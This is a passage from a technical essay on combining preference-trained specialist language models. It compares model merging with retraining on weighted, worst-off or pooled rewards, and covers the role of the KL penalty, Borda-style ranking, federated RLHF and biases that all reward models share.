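Suppose, as an extreme case, that one reward is exactly the negative of the other and both have equal weight. The combined reward is zero for every response, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. If the specialists' task vectors are also exact opposites, averaging them correctly returns the reference checkpoint. SAR-Merging would instead keep one specialist's change to each parameter and could produce a policy that suits neither objective. Methods that resolve conflicts between separate skills therefore need new tests before anyone uses them on conflicting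 preferences.

The small updates in Ren and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to training on learned rewards either. A policy that almost always gets the maximum score on unit tests has little left to learn. Learned reward models usually have no maximum score, so responses keep receiving different scores and training can keep moving the policy unless the KL penalty stops it. In the RMOD experiment described earlier, GRPO training on learned rewards moved a policy very far from its reference.

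DPO also differs in that it normally trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. Fixed data produced the largest updates in Ren and colleagues' comparison, but their fixed-data specialists used ordinary supervised training, so the size of DPO updates must be measured separately. The DPO experiments in the previous section did not show that plain averaging can reliably replace mixing the data.

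The check on predictions carries over best. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the right-hand side is the product rule from multi-objective decoding. So if the preference specialists reached their exact solutions with the same β, a close fit on whole responses would mean that the merged model behaves like the optimal policy for the 70/30 reward. The developer can compute the fit without training anything, using only the specialists, the reference policy and some unlabelled prompts.

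A merged model that fits closely would still inherit the specialists' faults. If the harmlessness specialist refuses every question that mentions a drug, the merged model will reproduce 30% of that tendency in its log-probabilities and still pass the check.

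## What finished policies do not reveal about preferences

Every method of combining specialists uses finished policies in place of the preferences behind them. The developer can discard the comparisons and the reward models and keep only the trained models. This loses nothing if four premises hold:

1. Each specialist is the best possible policy for its group's reward, given the reference policy and β.
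2. The specialist and the reference policy together determine that reward, apart from details that do not matter.
3. The developer's rule for balancing the groups needs only what the policies determine.
4. The rewards still describe what people want.

Earlier sections dealt with specialists that fall short of their optimum. The other premises can fail even when training is perfect.

### A compromise that the specialists hide

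Shi and colleagues give an example with four possible responses, two groups and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

| Response | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both groups count equally, the best policy always writes C. Group 1's specialist always writes A, and group 2's always writes B. Swapping the rewards of C and D changes the best policy to one that always writes D, but doesn't change either specialist.

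A rule that uses only the specialists must therefore produce the same policy in both cases. If that policy writes C with probability c and D with probability d, its expected reward is 0.5c in one case and 0.5d in the other. Since c + d is at most 1, the reward in at least one case is no more than 0.25, half of what was available. Scaling up all the rewards scales up the loss by the same factor, so the loss has no upper limit. A reward model for either group would settle the question, because it scores C and D directly.

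### How a KL penalty restores the information

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. If the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability and β is 1, group 1's specialist writes A 47% of the time, C 29%, D 17% and B 6%. Group 2's specialist writes B 47% of the time and A 6%, with the same figures for C and D. Both specialists prefer C to D, and the product rule gives C about 35% and each of the others about 22%. This is the exact optimum when the two groups have equal weight.

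Shi and colleagues prove that a penalty does this only if its slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. The KL divergence meets this condition, but the chi-squared divergence, which measures squared relative differences from the reference policy, does not. With a small β, a chi-squared penalty lets group 1's specialist give C and D a probability of exactly zero, and the compromise disappears again. The KL penalty therefore preserves information about the responses each specialist rejects, as well as limiting over-optimisation.

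That information gets harder to read as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, group 1's specialist writes A 99.3% of the time, C about once in 150 responses and D about once in 22,000. In theory the product rule still works and gives C a probability of 98%. But the result depends on the ratio between two very small probabilities, and training gives little information about either.

PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples. As the policy moves toward A, it produces C and D less often, and its probabilities for them depend on early samples and on how the network generalises. Suppose both specialists finish with C and D at 0.3% each. This error lowers each specialist's average reward by only about 0.001, so ordinary testing would miss it, but the combined policy would choose between C and D almost at random, as it would with no penalty. DPO avoids this dependence on sampling because it trains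 on fixed pairs, but it has the same difficulty with responses unlike any in its data.

Retraining has an advantage here because, once a run with equal weights samples the compromise C, the combined reward leads the policy to produce C more often, which yields more evidence about it. A specialist learns to produce C less often because its own group prefers something else. But if the reference policy produces C only once in a million responses, a run of 60,000 responses has a 94% chance of never sampling it, whether the developer retrains or combines specialists.

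### What can be computed from a specialist

Rearranging the exact solution, as DPO does, gives the reward behind specialist i:

$$r_i(x,y)=\beta_i\log\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+c_i(x)$$

The policies do not reveal the constant c_i(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. Adding 5 points to all of a group's rewards leaves its specialist unchanged. So a group that is content with every answer can have the same specialist as a group that is angry about all of them.

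The formula also requires β. If a specialist's log-ratio is 2 higher for one response than for another, the reward gap is 0.2 when β is 0.1 and 2 when β is 1. Without β, the developer knows the order of a group's preferences but not their strength relative to another group's. The β in the training settings can also give the wrong gap, because a run that stops early may end close to the optimum for a larger β.

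The unknown constant does no harm to a weighted sum of rewards, because it disappears when the product rule rescales the probabilities.

It also cancels when a developer asks how far each group falls short of its own best policy. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, call this shortfall, measured in reward minus the KL penalty, the alignment gap. As noted earlier, it equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the specialist, so a developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and comparing the two models' probabilities. It is also possible to look for the policy whose largest shortfall is as small as possible. If all specialists share one β, that policy is a product of the specialists, with weights that minimise

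$$\sum_y\prod_i\pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}$$

At the solution, every group with a positive weight has the same shortfall.

A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group is different, because it has to know which group is worst off. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, which the reference policy writes equally often. Group 1's rewards for them are 2 and 0. Group 2 prefers B by one point, so its rewards could be 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. Its specialist is identical in all three cases. If β is close to zero, the rules choose A this often:

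| Rule | Group 2: 0 and 1 | Group 2: 1 and 2 | Group 2: 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the equally weighted sum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimise the largest shortfall | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximise the smallest gain over the reference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The answers in the last row change even though the specialists stay the same, so no method of combining specialists can follow that rule. The other three rules remain available, but they protect the groups to very different degrees. In this example, requiring every group to gain over the reference leaves the policy unchanged, because any change helps one group and hurts the other.

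Keeping the comparisons would not recover the missing reward levels, because comparisons also reveal only reward gaps. The developer would need to ask another kind of question, such as whether a response is acceptable at all. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

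### Ranks instead of rewards

Even when β is known, a point of reward may not represent the same strength of preference in two groups. The Bradley-Terry model assigns larger reward gaps to a group whose members agree, which gives that group more influence on a weighted sum of rewards, even if its members do not care more about the answer.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid adding rewards for this reason. They study training without a KL penalty and assume that a developer can recover each person's reward function up to its scale and a constant. They measure how much a person likes a policy by the share of all possible policies that person likes less, which stays the same if that person's rewards are doubled. They prove that some policy is always preferred by everyone to at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, however many people there are.

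One study tested several rules for combining people's preferences, using a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one test, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. Maximising the sum of rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the worst-off person's reward gave 0.29, and maximising the lowest rank across all five people gave 0.02.

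The method does not carry over directly to language models. Almost all possible policies over text produce gibberish, so every group would rank any fluent policy near the top. A developer could instead sample responses from the reference policy and rank them by each specialist's log-ratio. This ranking does not depend on β or the unknown constants.

The Borda count, a voting rule, turns such rankings into a choice. With four responses, each group gives 3 points to its favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the rest in order. In the example from Shi and colleagues, group 1 ranks the responses A, C, D, B and group 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. C gets 4 points, A and B get 3 each, and D gets 2, so C, the compromise, wins. The specialists still have to rank C above D correctly, and a small β makes that ranking unreliable.

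### Pooling the comparisons

Halpern and colleagues show that when one reward model is trained on everybody's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry method, it also ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided that data is unlimited and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can disagree with a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Suppose 30% of people choose A over B 99% of the time, a reward gap of 4.6, while the other 70% choose B over A 75% of the time, a gap of 1.1. The weighted sum is higher for A, by 0.3 × 4.6 − 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.61. In the pooled comparisons, people choose A only 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 25% = 47% of the time, so the pooled reward model gives B the higher reward.

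Combining two perfect specialists at 30/70 will therefore produce a different policy from training perfectly on the pooled data. Experiments that compare merged models with models trained on mixed data, such as the earlier one on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, may be measuring this difference as well as the quality of the merge.

Pooling has other weaknesses. Adding near-copies of a response to the comparisons can change the scores of the other responses. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a reward model with too few adjustable features can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

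### Learning the groups' rewards separately

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how pooling preferences affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with opposing tastes and trained one reward model on everyone's choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

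Their alternative is to learn a separate reward model for each group. The developer starts with two reward models, assigns each person to the one that better predicts that person's choices, retrains both, and repeats. This requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no group labels. In the experiments, the procedure sorted every simulated person correctly after four rounds. PPO then trains a single policy, at each step using the reward model of the group whose average reward is currently lowest.

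The team tested this with Tulu2-7B on the three pairs of opposing preferences from Personalized Soups. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was outnumbered in the last column:

| Preference pair | Worst-off rule | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
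| Second | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the lead over pooling with equal groups could easily be chance. The minority's gain of 10 to 15 points over ten-to-one pooling is more convincing because it appears in all three pairs. The experiment did not include merged specialists, so it doesn't show whether training on the separate rewards was better than averaging two policies.

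The objective also depends on absolute reward levels, which cannot be determined from comparisons. If one reward model scores everything 3 points higher than the other, PPO may train for only one of the groups. Subtracting each group's average reward under the reference policy would fix the levels, but the rule would then protect each group's gain instead of its absolute reward. Using the alignment gap would also work, but it would require training a specialist for each group first.

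Some datasets record how many people chose each response but not who they were. For such data, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who do. Few models are needed, since even using the true rewards of 25 people picked at random would keep the expected squared error to 0.01 or less, however large the population. In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models based on Llama 3 8B matched the vote shares better than any single reward that picks only one response in each pair.

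The method needs several votes on each comparison, and even then it cannot identify real groups. Suppose people split evenly on two questions, one about length and one about tone. Half of them might want short, friendly answers and the other half long, formal ones, or half might want short, formal answers and the other half long, friendly ones. Both divisions would produce the same votes, but the specialists trained on them would be quite different.

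### Private data

Groups that cannot pool their data can still take part in one training run. In federated RLHF, a central server generates responses, and each group scores them on its own computers and returns only the scores, so no group has to share its comparisons or reward model. The server then combines the scores into a reward for PPO. If it uses a weighted average, this amounts to ordinary retraining with those weights.

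*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares using the average, lowest or highest of the groups' scores with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, with each country treated as a group.

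The study's results do not clearly support its conclusion that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served country without reducing overall performance. When the model ranked answers and the reward was a position-weighted score, the adaptive rule averaged 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the plain average, but for the worst-served country it scored 0.45, compared with 0.47. The study also did not test merged specialists, and its multiple-choice surveys are much simpler than open-ended conversation.

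Federated training requires every group to score new responses throughout the run, and again for each new weighting. Combining specialist models instead lets each group train its model once, share it and then leave. This suits hospitals or companies that can't keep a scoring service running for someone else, and developers who expect the weighting to change.

Both arrangements reveal something about a group's preferences. Anyone with a specialist, its reference policy and β can calculate how much the group prefers one response to another, for any prompt. A specialist may also reproduce text from its training data. Federated scores reveal preferences only for the responses that are scored, so a group that wants to limit what others learn may prefer federated scoring.

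### When to combine policies and when to combine preferences

Combining policies is reasonable if the developer wants to maximize a weighted sum of the groups' rewards or keep the largest shortfall small, knows each specialist's β, and expects the specialists to still write good compromises fairly often. To test the last condition, the developer can have people write a few compromise answers and check whether each specialist's log-ratios rank them as members of the group it was trained for do.

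If the specialists fail this test, it is better to combine the groups' rewards and retrain, because training can reinforce a compromise once it appears. Combining preferences is also better if nobody knows which people belong to which group, or if the worst-off group's absolute reward matters and the developer can collect ratings with a common zero point.

### Cases that need new training data

A developer with specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness may later want answers that also cite their sources. If two responses score equally on both existing objectives but only one has citations, both specialists leave the odds between them exactly as they were in the reference policy. Every product of the specialists does the same, so no weighting can make citations more common in such cases. The developer needs comparisons or an automatic check for citations, and can use them either to train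 a third specialist or to retrain on all three rewards.

Changed preferences are easy to handle if only the weighting has changed. But if a group that used to like long answers now wants short ones, its specialist still reflects the old taste. A developer can test for this by collecting 400 new comparisons and counting how often the specialist's log-ratio predicts the choice. If an earlier test of the same size gave 70% and the new one gives 60%, the drop is about three times its standard error, which is reason enough to collect more comparisons and update that specialist.

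A flaw that all the specialists share is harder to detect, because they agree about it. If the same error b is present in every reward, then

$$\sum_i w_i(r_i+b)=\sum_i w_ir_i+b$$

since the weights sum to one. If every reward model gives an extra 0.5 points to answers that sound confident, then at β = 0.1 every combination multiplies the odds of such answers by about 148. Independent errors behave differently, and an equal mix of four specialists halves their typical size.

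Retraining on the same reward models also reproduces the shared error, so the developer needs new comparisons from judges who do not make that error. In Personalized Soups, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and later disagreed with the human judges. New labels from GPT-4 would probably have repeated whatever caused that disagreement.
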